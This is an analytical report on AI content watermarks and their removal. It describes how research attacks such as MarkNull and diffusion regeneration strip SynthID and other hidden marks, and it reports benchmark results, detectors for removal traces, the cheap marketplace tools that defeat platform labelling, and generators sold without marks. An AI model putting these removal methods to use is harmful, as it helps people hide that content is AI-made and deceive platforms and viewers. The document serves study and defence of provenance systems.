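In January 2026, NewsGuard removed the visible mark from five Gemini images, and Gemini still recognised all five. In August, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *MARKNULL* that they had run nine attacks on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. After eight of the attacks, Gemini no longer found SynthID in any of the pictures.

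The two results are compatible because the edits were so different. Erasing a logo changes one small patch. In the earlier example of an 80-pixel logo on a 1,000-pixel square, the patch is 0.64% of the picture, and the hidden watermark in the rest is untouched. SynthID should survive much larger changes than that. The attacks that succeeded in August altered pixels across the whole picture. So a person who erases the star removes the sign meant for viewers and leaves the one meant for software. (Five pictures are too few to estimate a rate, since a detector that worked only 55% of the time would still get five in a row right about once in 20 tries.)

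Cao and colleagues' MarkNull attack exploits a faint correlation between a diffusion model's picture and the noise the model started from. The attacker uses a public generator to encode the picture and estimate its starting noise. The encoding and the estimated noise are both long lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions in space. The attack adjusts the encoding until the two directions are at right angles, as they nearly always are for unrelated lists of that length. A penalty on visible changes keeps the picture close to the watermarked original. A faster version, MarkNull-A, trains a network to do this in one step and takes half a second per picture.

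This argument applies to watermarks in the starting noise. SynthID is added later, so for watermarks of its kind Cao and colleagues rely instead on the explanation for ordinary regeneration. The table compares five of the nine attacks. The quality score combines five automatic measures and runs from 0 to 5. The last column shows the average percentage of bits that the detectors still read correctly across eight research watermarks. Guessing would give 50%.

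| Attack | SynthID lost (of 20) | Quality score | Bits still correct in research marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression network | 0 | 4.07 | 80% |
| Diffusion regeneration | 20 | 3.66 | 79% |
| UnMarker | 20 | 2.86 | 92% |
| MarkNull | 20 | 3.87 | 53% |
| MarkNull-A | 20 | 3.70 | 57% |

The other four attacks also removed SynthID from all 20 pictures, with quality scores from 1.21 to 3.45. The diffusion regeneration attack of 2023 was enough to remove SynthID, so MarkNull's new idea doesn't seem necessary for that, though it left slightly better pictures.

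If an attack succeeds on all 20 pictures tested, we can say with 95% confidence that it works on at least 86% of pictures like these. That is strong evidence that general-purpose methods can remove SynthID. But the sample is too small to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 99.9%, or to show which of the eight attacks is the most reliable. All eight used the same 20 pictures, so the results aren't 160 independent trials. The pictures also came from a single generator, with prompts from a collection written for Stable Diffusion.

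Cao and colleagues don't report Gemini's results for the 20 pictures before any attack, and Google may leave some pictures unmarked, such as nearly uniform ones. But Gemini recognised all 20 after the compression network attack, so all of them must have carried a readable mark. That result also supports Google's claim about weak regeneration.

UnMarker hardly damaged the research marks but removed SynthID every time, which is harder to explain. Gemini's detector may require a closer match than the research detectors do, as a detector used on billions of pictures must. The results also seem to depend heavily on how people run UnMarker. Cao and colleagues found that 93% of Stable Signature's bits survived it, while Kassis and Hengartner reported a detection rate of only 4% for that mark.

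MarkNull doesn't defeat every watermark either. It left 65% of VINE's bits correct, and VINE's detector needs only 62% to report a mark at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it would still detect the mark in a typical attacked picture. Tree-Ring's detector still found 43% of Tree-Ring marks.

Cao and colleagues conclude from automatic measures and sample pictures that the attacked pictures look almost the same as the originals. A milder setting of MarkNull also removed SynthID every time, with a typical error of about 14 levels out of 255. That is more than the 8 levels Zhao and colleagues allowed in their regeneration tests, although a large pixel error can be hard to see if it only shifts texture.

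On this evidence, Google has not met its goal of making attacks too expensive at scale, since half a second of computing costs very little. Cao and colleagues said they would report the weakness to Google. An updated detector might recover some marks if enough of each mark survived the attack.

Outsiders know even less about most other companies' watermarks. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for only six, and fooled five of those. That count doesn't show how often each detector fails, and the Reuters test of Meta's detector on cropped pictures is more useful for that. But the seven missing detectors may matter more to the public, because even a strong watermark doesn't help people who can't check for it.

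### Marks added afterwards compared with marks built in

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of hidden watermarks so far, tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. Of the 32, 26 were post-hoc and six were built into the generator. They included public watermarks released by Adobe, Microsoft and Meta, but not SynthID. The tests used 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, producing more than 2.8 million processed images, with the false-alarm rate set at 0.01%.

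No watermark survived every attack. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees defeated many marks that had withstood compression and noise, because their detectors search for the pattern in a certain position. Marks whose detectors realign the picture first did better. A news photograph tilted by 30 degrees would look odd, though, so rotation is probably less of a threat in practice than regeneration, which leaves the picture upright.

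Regeneration was also the most destructive kind of attack. When Abud and colleagues rebuilt pictures with FLUX, a newer image generator than most earlier tests used, the detectors for most post-hoc marks did little better than chance. Two built-in marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived much better. The researchers conclude that only built-in marks reliably survive regeneration.

That conclusion is too broad. They count Stable Signature as built in, but a single regeneration removed it in *WAVES*. Survival seems to depend on whether the mark is in the picture's layout or, like Stable Signature's, in its fine detail. Tests by Cao and colleagues also suggest this. The diffusion regeneration that erased SynthID from all 20 pictures left 99.7% of Gaussian Shading's bits correct.

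Even a mark in the layout can fail against an attack aimed at it. MarkNull left only 42% of Gaussian Shading's bits correct, too few for its detector to find the mark. Abud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover attacks fully tailored to each watermark, so their ranking is a better guide to attacks with general-purpose tools than to attacks by a determined specialist. Google's choice of a post-hoc mark still gives up some protection against attacks that need the least knowledge of the mark, in exchange for a single detector that works for every model.

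Pictures rebuilt with FLUX differed a lot from the marked originals, but they scored at or near the top on two automatic measures of how good a picture looks by itself. This weakens an argument that Liang and colleagues made about StegaStamp, that removing a strong mark would leave flaws viewers could see. Somebody spreading a fake only needs the picture to look good by itself. But automatic scores can't establish what viewers would notice.

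Picture size also affects the results. Abud and colleagues repeated the tests of 24 post-hoc marks on five collections of pictures. The average detection rate after an attack rose from 59% for pictures 299 pixels square to 73% for pictures of about 2,040 by 1,300 pixels. Most detectors shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels a side before reading it, which averages out small disturbances. Programs that smooth away faint patterns caused errors in 17% of the mark's bits in the small pictures and 9% in the large ones. Regeneration caused errors in 37% and 31%. Tests on small pictures therefore overstate how well many attacks work, though much less so for regeneration.

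They also tested re-watermarking. As in the tests by Bulychev and colleagues, applying the same method a second time usually erased the first mark, but marks made with a secret key could survive if the second key was different. Google and OpenAI now both use SynthID. If it behaves like most of the neural marks in the test, editing an OpenAI picture with Gemini might overwrite OpenAI's mark, and OpenAI's checking page would then fail to recognise the picture.

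### Whether a cleaned image looks untouched

People who remove a watermark usually want the picture to pass as an ordinary one, so evading the watermark's detector may not be enough. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) looked for traces that removal leaves in the image. They ran five attacks with public programs and examined the published output of a sixth.

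For each attack, the researchers trained a separate program to recognise its output and tested it on pictures it had not seen. For three of the attacks, they started with about 158,000 pictures, including photographs, art and AI-made images, and ran half of them through the attack. They then applied everyday edits, such as cropping, blurring and compression, to 20,000 pictures from each half, so that an edit alone would not show that a picture had been attacked. They used smaller collections for the other attacks, partly because some work only on images from one generator.

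They also ran each of the five public attacks on 150 marked pictures. The mark was encoded in the signs (positive or negative) of the starting noise, and this kind of mark resists ordinary regeneration. An attack succeeded only if the mark was gone, the picture stayed close to the original, and the trace detector did not flag it.

| Attack | Traces found at a 1% false-alarm rate | At 0.1% | Mark gone (of 150) | Close to original | Traces missed | All three |
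|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 99.9% | 99.8% | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 99.8% | 94.6% | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration guided by content and layout | 99.95% | 99.0% | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawing as the next frame of a video | 99.6% | 93.7% | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated repainting of small patches | 99.1% | 96.2% | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three checks. For the sixth attack, the trace detector caught 99.5% of the published pictures at the 1% rate.

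Goonatilake and Ateniese checked whether something trivial, such as file size, could explain this. Attacked files tended to be larger, so they saved every picture in an uncompressed format that makes all files the same size. The detectors did just as well. They also tested pictures that had been through a light, harmless version of the same processing. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these, so light processing by an image generator rarely triggers them. Heavier processing for legitimate purposes, such as restoring an old photograph with AI, might trigger them more often.

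Reposting weakens the traces of some attacks much more than others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector for UnMarker caught 97% of its pictures after light JPEG compression and 75% after heavier compression. At a 0.1% rate, it caught 92% and 28%. Goonatilake and Ateniese also imitated a social platform by compressing and resizing the pictures, then measured how often a detector scored an attacked picture higher than an unattacked one, where guessing would give 50%. The result was 77% for UnMarker and at least 99.5% for the other five attacks. Most traces would therefore probably survive an ordinary repost, but UnMarker's might not. Training its detector on compressed pictures could help, but Goonatilake and Ateniese didn't test that or post any pictures to a real platform.

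A platform that relied on the detectors alone would make too many false accusations. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has been through a remover, and a detector catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million pictures, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. The detector would be more useful to an investigator who already has reasons to doubt a picture.

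Even a correct alarm shows only that somebody ran the picture through a remover. Many of the training pictures were real photographs, so the detectors learned to recognise the processing, whatever the picture's origin. Somebody could cast suspicion on a genuine photograph of the flooded station by running it through a remover so that the detector flags it.

The detectors also had the advantage of being trained on the attacks they had to detect. A single detector trained on all six attacks caught 97.6% of the attacked pictures at the 1% rate, but that doesn't show how well it would detect a remover it wasn't trained on, such as MarkNull. Cao and colleagues tried to detect MarkNull with their own method, which rebuilds a picture with a diffusion model and measures how much it changes. Attacked pictures generally changed more than untouched ones, but the two groups overlapped, especially for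 MarkNull-A.

An attacker who has a trace detector can also alter images to evade it. Goonatilake and Ateniese made small further changes to 6,000 cleaned pictures and fooled the original detector 99.97% of the time. A new detector trained on the altered pictures could tell them from clean ones almost perfectly. A defender who obtains examples can therefore catch up, but a public detector that never changes would be easy to beat.

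In theory, a remover could leave no traces. It would keep what a picture shows and replace the fine detail that may vary with a fresh sample of the detail in unmarked pictures of the same scene. The output would be statistically identical to unmarked pictures, so any detector would flag both equally often. Nobody knows how to build such a remover for real images. Goonatilake and Ateniese tried a rough approximation, which repainted small patches and favoured versions that two stand-in detectors scored as unprocessed. Of 30 pictures, 26 lost the watermark but still showed traces of removal, and the other four kept the watermark and showed no traces.

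## Who sells watermark removal and what the tools do

Most people who want to remove a watermark will use a website, app or program built by somebody else rather than run a research attack themselves. Many of these tools use much simpler methods, such as deleting metadata or painting over a logo. They can still be worth paying for, because platforms often check little more than the metadata when deciding whether to label an image.

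### From stock photographs to AI marks

Watermark removal tools are older than AI watermarks. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, points out that people have always made tools for stripping metadata and watermarks, often to evade copyright claims. DesignTAXI's *AI App That Instantly Erases Watermarks At No Cost Sparks Trepidation* describes a free one-click remover released in March 2022. Designers noticed it in January 2023, when many were already angry that AI companies had trained image generators on their work. One of them, Tobias van Schneider, thought it worked much like a fill tool that Photoshop already had, but with fewer steps. Digital Camera World objected that a similar remover, free for personal use but requiring a subscription for commercial use, made photographers' work easier to steal.

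Moving from agency logos to AI logos took little new technology, since inpainting works the same way whatever the logo shows. The customers changed more, because people who erase an AI company's logo may have made the picture themselves, rather than taking someone else's photograph as people who erase a stock agency's logo usually do. This makes the product much easier to advertise. Van Wijk (2025), in *Clean Images, Clear Rights*, recommends removers to creators and teams as a way to save hours of retouching, and tells them to compare how well each tool handles tiled logos, large batches and video.

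### Suppliers and prices

Single-purpose websites are probably the simplest to use. The user uploads a marked file and downloads a copy without the mark, often for free. Suppliers tend to give away whatever costs them least. On Product Hunt, where developers announce new products, the maker of one text cleaner offers unlimited free deletion of hidden characters, which runs in the user's browser. Users get only ten free rewrites a day, which need a language model that costs money to run.

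General photo and video editors include watermark removal among their features. Neal Schaffer, a marketing blog, lists removers for business users and notes that almost all of them have other functions. Alphr's *Best Sora Watermark Remover* recommends a general media editor for erasing the logo on Sora videos. AI assistants can also remove watermarks, and TechRadar has warned that people can use Gemini's image features to do so. An editor that can remove a lamp post from a photo can usually remove a logo too, so a company would struggle to sell one function without the other.

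Open-source projects are free, and other people can build the code into their own products, so one project can supply many websites. Some of the code comes from researchers, such as the University of Waterloo team that published UnMarker. ScriptByAI, a site about AI tools, describes an image remover available both as free code and as a website for people who don't want to install anything.

The cheapest paid tools are on Chinese second-hand marketplaces. In *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, an investigation for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, 尹 (2026) found dozens of listings, most of them for 1 to 10 yuan (roughly 15 cents to $1.50). To be discreet, the sellers used a blurred screenshot or a plain block of text as the cover picture. They promised that treated images would pass the platforms' checks. Some social media tutorials led instead to a subscription app that looked like a teleprompter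 for people filming videos, but many of its features removed watermarks and other signs of AI. The app paid users to recruit new members.

| Supplier | What the customer pays | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Website for erasing photographers' logos | Nothing for personal use, a subscription for commercial use | Digital Camera World |
| Text-cleaning website | Nothing, with a limit of ten rewrites a day | Product Hunt |
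| General media editor | From $7.99 a month after a free trial | Alphr |
| Sellers on second-hand marketplaces | Mostly 1 to 10 yuan per tool | 尹 |
| Chinese "teleprompter" app | 19.8 yuan a month or 198 yuan a year | 尹 |

### The rush to erase Sora's logo

Within a week of Sora 2's launch in 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* had counted half a dozen websites that offered to erase the logo from the model's videos, all easy to find by searching social media. The reporters tried three, and each removed the logo within seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told them this was predictable, because removers for earlier AI models had also appeared within hours.

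Other testers, including Rubinson and Chomnalez, had the same experience. Removing the logo had become a routine step in preparing a test by January 2026, when NewsGuard used a different free tool to remove it from 20 Sora videos and test whether chatbots could still recognise them as AI-made.

404 Media's test was small and covered only the visible logo. The Sora app also added C2PA metadata, and the article does not report whether the three sites removed it. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that she had seen tools defeat the metadata by changing a video's hue and brightness, because the metadata then no longer matches the file.

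Tobac also pointed to an AI-made video in which a woman on a subway train proposes to a stranger. One copy had almost 5 million likes on TikTok and no watermark. That doesn't show that anybody used a removal tool, because the person who posted the video might have cropped it or had access to a version without the watermark.

### A jewellery shop that did not exist

The Southern Metropolis Daily test in June 2026 is better evidence of what cheap tools achieve, because the reporters posted the same pictures before and after running them through the tools. They generated several sets of handmade jewellery pictures and bought two tools on a second-hand marketplace and a membership of the teleprompter app. They opened accounts on several social platforms as a jewellery brand and posted the unaltered pictures without declaring that AI had made them. Every platform added an AI label within ten minutes.

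When the reporters posted the treated versions, none of the platforms labelled them. The platforms also failed to label a treated picture that originally had a visible "AI-generated" caption. Within days, the account had gained several followers, somebody had asked how to buy the earrings, and somebody else had proposed working together. 尹 reports no sales, so the test shows that the pictures could attract potential customers but not that the fake shop could have made money.

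Some tools changed the metadata fields that mentioned AI and added false data as a disguise. Others also roughened textures that looked too smooth for a photograph, to confuse programs that look for signs of AI in the picture itself. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, called these methods crude and said that a real hidden watermark would survive them.

He may be right about light noise, which many hidden watermarks can withstand. But the reporters don't seem to have checked the treated pictures with a watermark detector, so their test can't confirm it. It shows only that the pictures no longer contained whatever the platforms were checking for. Experts told the newspaper that platforms mostly scan the metadata for keywords, because examining the pixels of every upload would need a lot of computing power and slow down posting. If so, a tool costing a few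 yuan can get a picture past the platforms' checks without affecting the hidden watermark.

China bans such tools, but the reporters could still buy them openly in June, nearly two months after regulators began a campaign against people who sell them or teach others to remove AI labels.

### The rush to clean Claude's text

The third episode concerns text. In August 2026, Anthropic said that it would watermark text generated by its Claude models to comply with European law. Within days, Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, released a free removal program. According to IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), he built the first version in about five hours.

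Users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, can star a project, much like liking a post on social media. Meyer's project had 4,500 stars by August 13 (SC Media, *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update*, 2026), 11,000 by August 17 (36氪, *Claude水印一夜变废纸*, 2026), and more than 15,000 on August 19 (Dellinger, *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark*, 2026). In the United States, Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, according to Business Insider figures cited by Stanciuc (*Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, 2026).

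Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches entrepreneurs about AI, released a free browser tool for watermark removal. Ansh Aneja made one specifically for Claude, which reportedly went from no users to 8,500 in a day (林, 2026, *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識*). Nobody had independently tested whether these tools worked.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains why many removal tools could not have removed the watermark. A language model often has several equally good words to choose from, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day. Normally a random number determines which word it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, and a detector with the key can check whether the words in a passage fit this pattern. The watermark adds no hidden characters that a tool could delete.

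Suppose a passage has 400 such choices and half of them would match the key by luck. A marked passage might match on 240 instead of 200, which would happen by chance about once in 25,000 unmarked passages. (These numbers are invented, and real detectors use more elaborate scores.)

| Treatment | Expected matches (of 400) | How often an unmarked passage would match as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | About 1 in 25,000 |
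| Deleting hidden characters and metadata | 240 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| Light editing that changes a quarter of the choices | 230 | About 1 in 600 |
| A complete rewrite by another model | 200 | About half the time |

Deleting hidden characters doesn't affect this watermark because it changes none of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes it. However, the rewrite may also lose good sentences and the writer's tone, as 虎嗅网 warns in *Claude水印被开源工具光速破解，AI水印攻防战升级* (2026). If the model used for the rewrite also watermarks its text, the new version will carry that model's watermark instead.

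According to SC Media, Meyer acknowledged on August 13, when his project already had 4,500 stars, that the rewriting part did not work yet. The tool therefore couldn't have removed a watermark in the first days of the rush. The text people were cleaning with it probably had no watermark either. Several news reports describe the watermark as active from August 2, but on August 14 Anthropic was still writing that "future" Claude models would carry it and that it was working on adding it to older ones.

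Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists the watermark for all the main Claude models, except for some older ones when developers change certain settings.

According to 虎嗅网, Meyer's project also deletes metadata from image files and can regenerate pictures to remove watermarks in the pixels. Claude's image files carry only C2PA metadata, so regeneration is useful only against other companies' watermarks, such as SynthID.

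### What buyers can check

Whether a buyer can check the result depends on what the tool does.

| What the tool does | What it can remove | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes metadata | C2PA data and plain IPTC fields | With a free metadata checker |
| Paints over part of the picture | A visible watermark | By eye |
| Deletes hidden characters from text | Stray invisible characters, but not Claude's watermark | With a program that displays the characters |
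| Rewrites text with another model | A watermark in the choice of words | Only with the AI company's detector |
| Regenerates the picture | Many hidden watermarks | With the AI company's detector, if it is public |

Almost no buyer can check whether a remover has worked on Claude's text, because Anthropic's detector is still in private preview. It is open to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own output. Buyers of image removers can check for Google's and OpenAI's SynthID marks, since both companies let the public do so, but a picture that passes may still carry traces of the removal. An ordinary customer wouldn't have the detectors that Goonatilake and Ateniese trained to find those traces, and so can't test a seller's promise that the result is "undetectable".

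Some suppliers are open about their tools' limits. HCODX tells users that its *AI Text Watermark Remover* deletes only hidden characters and won't defeat a watermark in the choice of words. The maker on Product Hunt avoids guaranteeing a bypass and says that most competing tools handle only one of the two kinds of text mark.

Longer lists of supported marks deserve more suspicion. ScriptByAI's list for the open-source image remover has 14 entries, covering both image generators and watermarking methods. Twelve involve metadata, which any tool can delete, and seven involve a hidden watermark. Tree-Ring's watermark often survived regeneration in *WAVES*, but the list includes it without giving a success rate for removal. For Meta, the list includes only the plain IPTC field. A customer who relied on it for a Muse Image picture might delete that field and post the picture with Content Seal still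 in it.

The list is also inconsistent. It shows no hidden watermark for OpenAI's DALL-E, but describes Microsoft Designer's images as carrying SynthID because they come from DALL-E.

### Scams and uploaded files

Some sellers offer to remove marks that don't exist. In August 2025, a free website called *Claude Watermark Cleaner* was offering to delete hidden signatures that Claude supposedly put in its text. Anthropic did not announce a watermark until a year later, and that watermark did not use hidden characters. Visitors who pasted in text and got back a "clean" copy could not tell that there had been nothing to remove.

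In a related scheme, some text detectors falsely label writing as AI-generated, then offer to "humanize" it for a fee. AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanize' scam* (2026) reported in April that detectors had done this with an Iranian news dispatch and a literary classic. The sellers profit from false alarms, so they have little reason to reduce them. The same scheme would work with images, since most people can't tell whether a warning about a hidden watermark is true.

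Other sites may be dangerous even to visit. Qué!'s *Las apps que prometen borrar las marcas de agua IA de Claude* (2026) relays a warning from Forbes that most apps promising to erase Claude's watermark steal data or install malware. *Watermark sur Claude* (Jonniaux, 2026) also calls such sites a scam. "Most" may be too strong for the whole trade, since every remover 404 Media tried on Sora's logo worked. But a rush like the one in August helps criminals, because worried people are looking for a product they have never used and can't evaluate.

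Even an honest website receives a copy of whatever the user uploads. ClawHub's *AI Remove Watermark* (2026) is a security review of a removal add-on for AI agents, which passed because it is supposed to send the user's picture to an outside server. The reviewers still advised users to check that they trusted the company behind the server, to keep their access key private because others could use it to spend their credits, and to upload only pictures they had permission to edit. The reviewers did not run the add-on, so the review can't show what happens to a picture after it reaches the server.

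How a service handles uploaded images matters more for watermark removal than for most photo editing. A person who wants to hide that an image is AI-generated gives a stranger the marked original and evidence that they wanted the mark removed, and the stranger could keep both.

Running a tool on one's own computer avoids the upload, and HCODX tells users they can disconnect from the internet once its page has loaded. But downloaded code may be able to read other files on the computer. SC Media describes the Claude removers as a potential supply-chain risk, meaning that harmful code could reach many users through a program they chose to install. According to 虎嗅网, some of Meyer's users were discussing how to build his tool into their AI agents, which may have access to far more than the text they are cleaning.

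### How common removal is

Nobody has a good count of how many people remove watermarks from AI images. The available figures measure interest in removal or the supply of tools, and each can mislead.

Counts of tools are the simplest measure of the market. 404 Media found half a dozen removal sites for Sora, Southern Metropolis Daily found dozens of marketplace listings, and Dellinger mentions dozens of tools for AI images and video. But several websites can run on the same open-source code, and one seller can post many listings. Counts also give rarely visited sites the same weight as popular ones, and they almost entirely miss general editors, which people may use for much of the watermark removal.

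GitHub stars show that developers noticed a project, but people can star it to save it for later or to support a protest without ever running it. Meyer's first 4,500 stars can't have measured successful removal, because the part of his program that could have removed the watermark didn't work. Stars also don't count people who use a website built on the code without visiting GitHub. Forks, which are personal copies of a project's code, show a little more commitment, though many never lead to anything. Dellinger reports thousands of forks of Meyer's project.

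Search interest covers a wider public, but Google Trends reports it only relative to the busiest moment in the period, which counts as 100. A rise from 50 to 80 could mean that searches went from 500 to 800 or from 5 million to 8 million. The people searching in August also included some who had just read about the watermark, and probably journalists writing about the removers. Searches for "AI watermark remover" could also be about either text or images.

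Website traffic would be a closer measure of actual use, but it includes visitors who upload nothing and repeat visits with the same file. It also leaves out software that runs on the user's own computer. Aneja's tool reportedly gained 8,500 users in a day, but it isn't clear whether a "user" is somebody who cleaned a document or somebody who opened the page.

Dollar estimates of the market's size are even less reliable. Many of the tools are free, and paid editors bundle removal with dozens of other features, so an analyst has to guess what share of a subscription to count. Companies that sell market reports or removal tools also benefit from a large estimate. Their figures are best treated as advertising unless the companies explain their methods.

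An AI company could measure watermark removal better than clicks do by taking a random sample of its own images that had spread online, matching them against stored copies, and counting how many had lost each mark. The count would still include marks lost through screenshots and recompression as well as deliberate removal.

Edwards expects most ordinary people not to remove the marks, because they don't bother with dubious outside apps. That seems plausible for hidden watermarks, which most people never notice. It is less convincing for logos, since people can see them and may be able to erase them with editing software they already have.

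### Why people say they want removal

Many of the stated reasons for removing watermarks have nothing to do with deception. Alphr's guide was for Sora users who wanted videos without a logo but didn't want to pay for the more expensive plan. Neal Schaffer's was for businesses that needed to change the branding on their own pictures or clean up their archives, and it warned that erasing an agency's logo doesn't give anyone the right to publish the photograph. HCODX recommends its tool for people whose websites or databases malfunction because of invisible characters in pasted text. The United Nations University describes the researchers' release of UnMarker's code as a way to help others understand watermarks' weaknesses and build better defences.

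The August rush was mostly about reputation. Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attribution but objects to a watermark that treats authorship as all or nothing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press release that could end up with an AI signature even though a person drafted it and Claude only tidied it up or translated it. 虎嗅网 describes the same worry among users who might spend ten hours on research and ask Claude only to polish the result. According to Edwards, some fiction writers feared for their careers.

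Anthropic says its detector may find no watermark after a light proofread, because so few words change, but that a translation does carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. The complaint is therefore stronger for translators than for people who only want their punctuation checked. It also applies to images, since their hidden watermarks don't show how much of a picture AI made either.

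In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) argues that marking mainly burdens people who use AI properly. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a Monash Lens article, quotes a Reddit user who thought the only reason to object to watermarks was to lie to people. The article accepts that it is somewhat self-serving to want AI's help and hide it, but points out that a watermark can't show how somebody used AI or whether they did anything wrong.

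Suppliers have no practical way to tell these customers apart, because a small company removing a logo from its own advertisement uploads the same kind of file as someone setting up a fake jewellery shop. But the marketplace sellers in China made their intended use fairly clear by promising that treated pictures would get past the platforms' checks.

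## AI images that never carried a mark

People who want an AI image without a mark often don't need a removal tool. Some companies leave the logo off for customers on an expensive plan, or for developers who connect their own software to the image generator. Others let every user turn the logo off. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) the developer has published, and run it without the program that adds the marks. A paid plan or a setting usually removes only the logo, while a person running an open-weight model can often leave out all three marks.

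### Unmarked videos from Sora

On the day it released Sora 2, OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that every video would carry a visible watermark "at launch" and that all of them would contain C2PA metadata. Less than two weeks later, around October 11, Roboin Blog (2025) reported that the watermark had disappeared from videos that ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, made from text prompts, including ones they had made earlier. OpenAI had not announced the change.

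The same month, The Washington Post found company documents saying that Pro users could download some videos without the logo. It also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor C2PA data, which is a signed record of a video's origin. The developer version left a bigger gap, because a Pro user's video could still contain that record. OpenAI had said that all Sora videos contained one, though it may have meant only videos from its own app. OpenAI also said it put invisible markers in Sora videos, but only its own staff could check for them, and it isn't clear whether developers' videos had them.

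A company can pay for developer access and sell the results to the public. One reseller advertised Sora videos at a fifth of the official price, with looser content restrictions and no watermark to remove. The advertisement doesn't show what buyers received, but the seller evidently expected the lack of a visible watermark to attract customers.

By March 2026, OpenAI was claiming less, saying in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that "many" videos carried a logo and that those made from photographs of real people would always carry one when shared. It still said that every Sora video contained C2PA data. OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on April 26, and *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the end date for developer access.

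### Google's optional star

Google also charged for unmarked images at first. In November 2025, it announced an image model in *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*. Images made on the free and Pro plans would still carry the star, but those made by Ultra subscribers or in AI Studio, a tool for developers, would not. Google said this was because professionals need "a clean visual canvas". Ultra cost $250 a month, and HotHardware's *Google Unveils Nano Banana Pro AI Model* reported sharp criticism of reserving images without a visible mark for the customers who paid most.

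Google said all of these images would carry SynthID, but it planned to add C2PA data in fewer products at first. Kohli and Richardson listed the Gemini app, Google's advertising service and its cloud platform for businesses, but not AI Studio. An image made in AI Studio that month may therefore have had only the hidden SynthID watermark.

On Google's developer forum, Lashari complained in *Regression* that the star disrupted work in which one AI picture becomes the starting point for another picture or a video. If the first frame has a star in the corner, the video model presumably treats it as part of the scene. A reply advised linking a paid developer account to AI Studio to remove the star.

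In July 2026, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints. Thousands responded, and removing the star watermark was among the ten most popular requests, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). The site had found signs of a setting to turn off the star three weeks before Google launched it. *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) argued that the change made sense because the star was ugly, easy to remove, and liable to cover something important, and because ChatGPT and Midjourney didn't add a logo.

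Google made its star watermark optional on August 14. According to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI generated media* (2026), the setting covers images, videos and songs made in Gemini and in Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, and will later extend to the Google Search app. Woodward called the change a "papercut fixed", and TechRadar quotes him as saying Google was balancing "creative control and safety", since SynthID and the C2PA data would remain. The star stays in countries whose laws require it, including China (whether EU law allows an optional logo is a separate question).

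This change removes the only mark viewers could see without a tool, though the marks that detectors read are the same as before. Viewers now have to suspect a picture and check it to learn anything about its origin. Google offers its check in the Gemini app only to people who have signed in, and few of them will upload every picture they scroll past. A social platform could check for them, but Pinterest and Instagram seemed to miss Google's images in Indicator's March 2026 audit. TechRadar suggests it may make more sense to assume everything is AI-made unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

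The star was never much use against deliberate deception. It was more useful on pictures whose makers had no reason to remove it, such as a joke image of a flooded station that strangers later share as news. The new setting may affect these pictures most. A designer who turns the star off for one advertisement will probably leave it off, and then everything else they make in Gemini will also lack a visible mark.

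### What 50 image generators added to their pictures

The largest companies' choices are weak evidence of what the hundreds of smaller image apps do. Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2025 test of 50 generators covered ten companies that run their own models, thirty of the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten popular models and demonstrations on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

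The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked instead for an image of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then read each system's documentation and any public code, checked the images' metadata, ran a C2PA checker, and tried the two hidden-watermark detectors they could find. One was Google's, and the other came from a free watermarking library that the open-weight developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use.

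The table counts their results by type of system.

| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark found | Of these, missing from some images | Visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Apps using another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Models and demonstrations on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Apps that don't name their model | 15 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
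| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 5 | 9 (18%) |

The 38% figure is generous because it includes five systems that marked only some of their test images, and eleven systems with easily lost metadata but no hidden watermark that the researchers could find.

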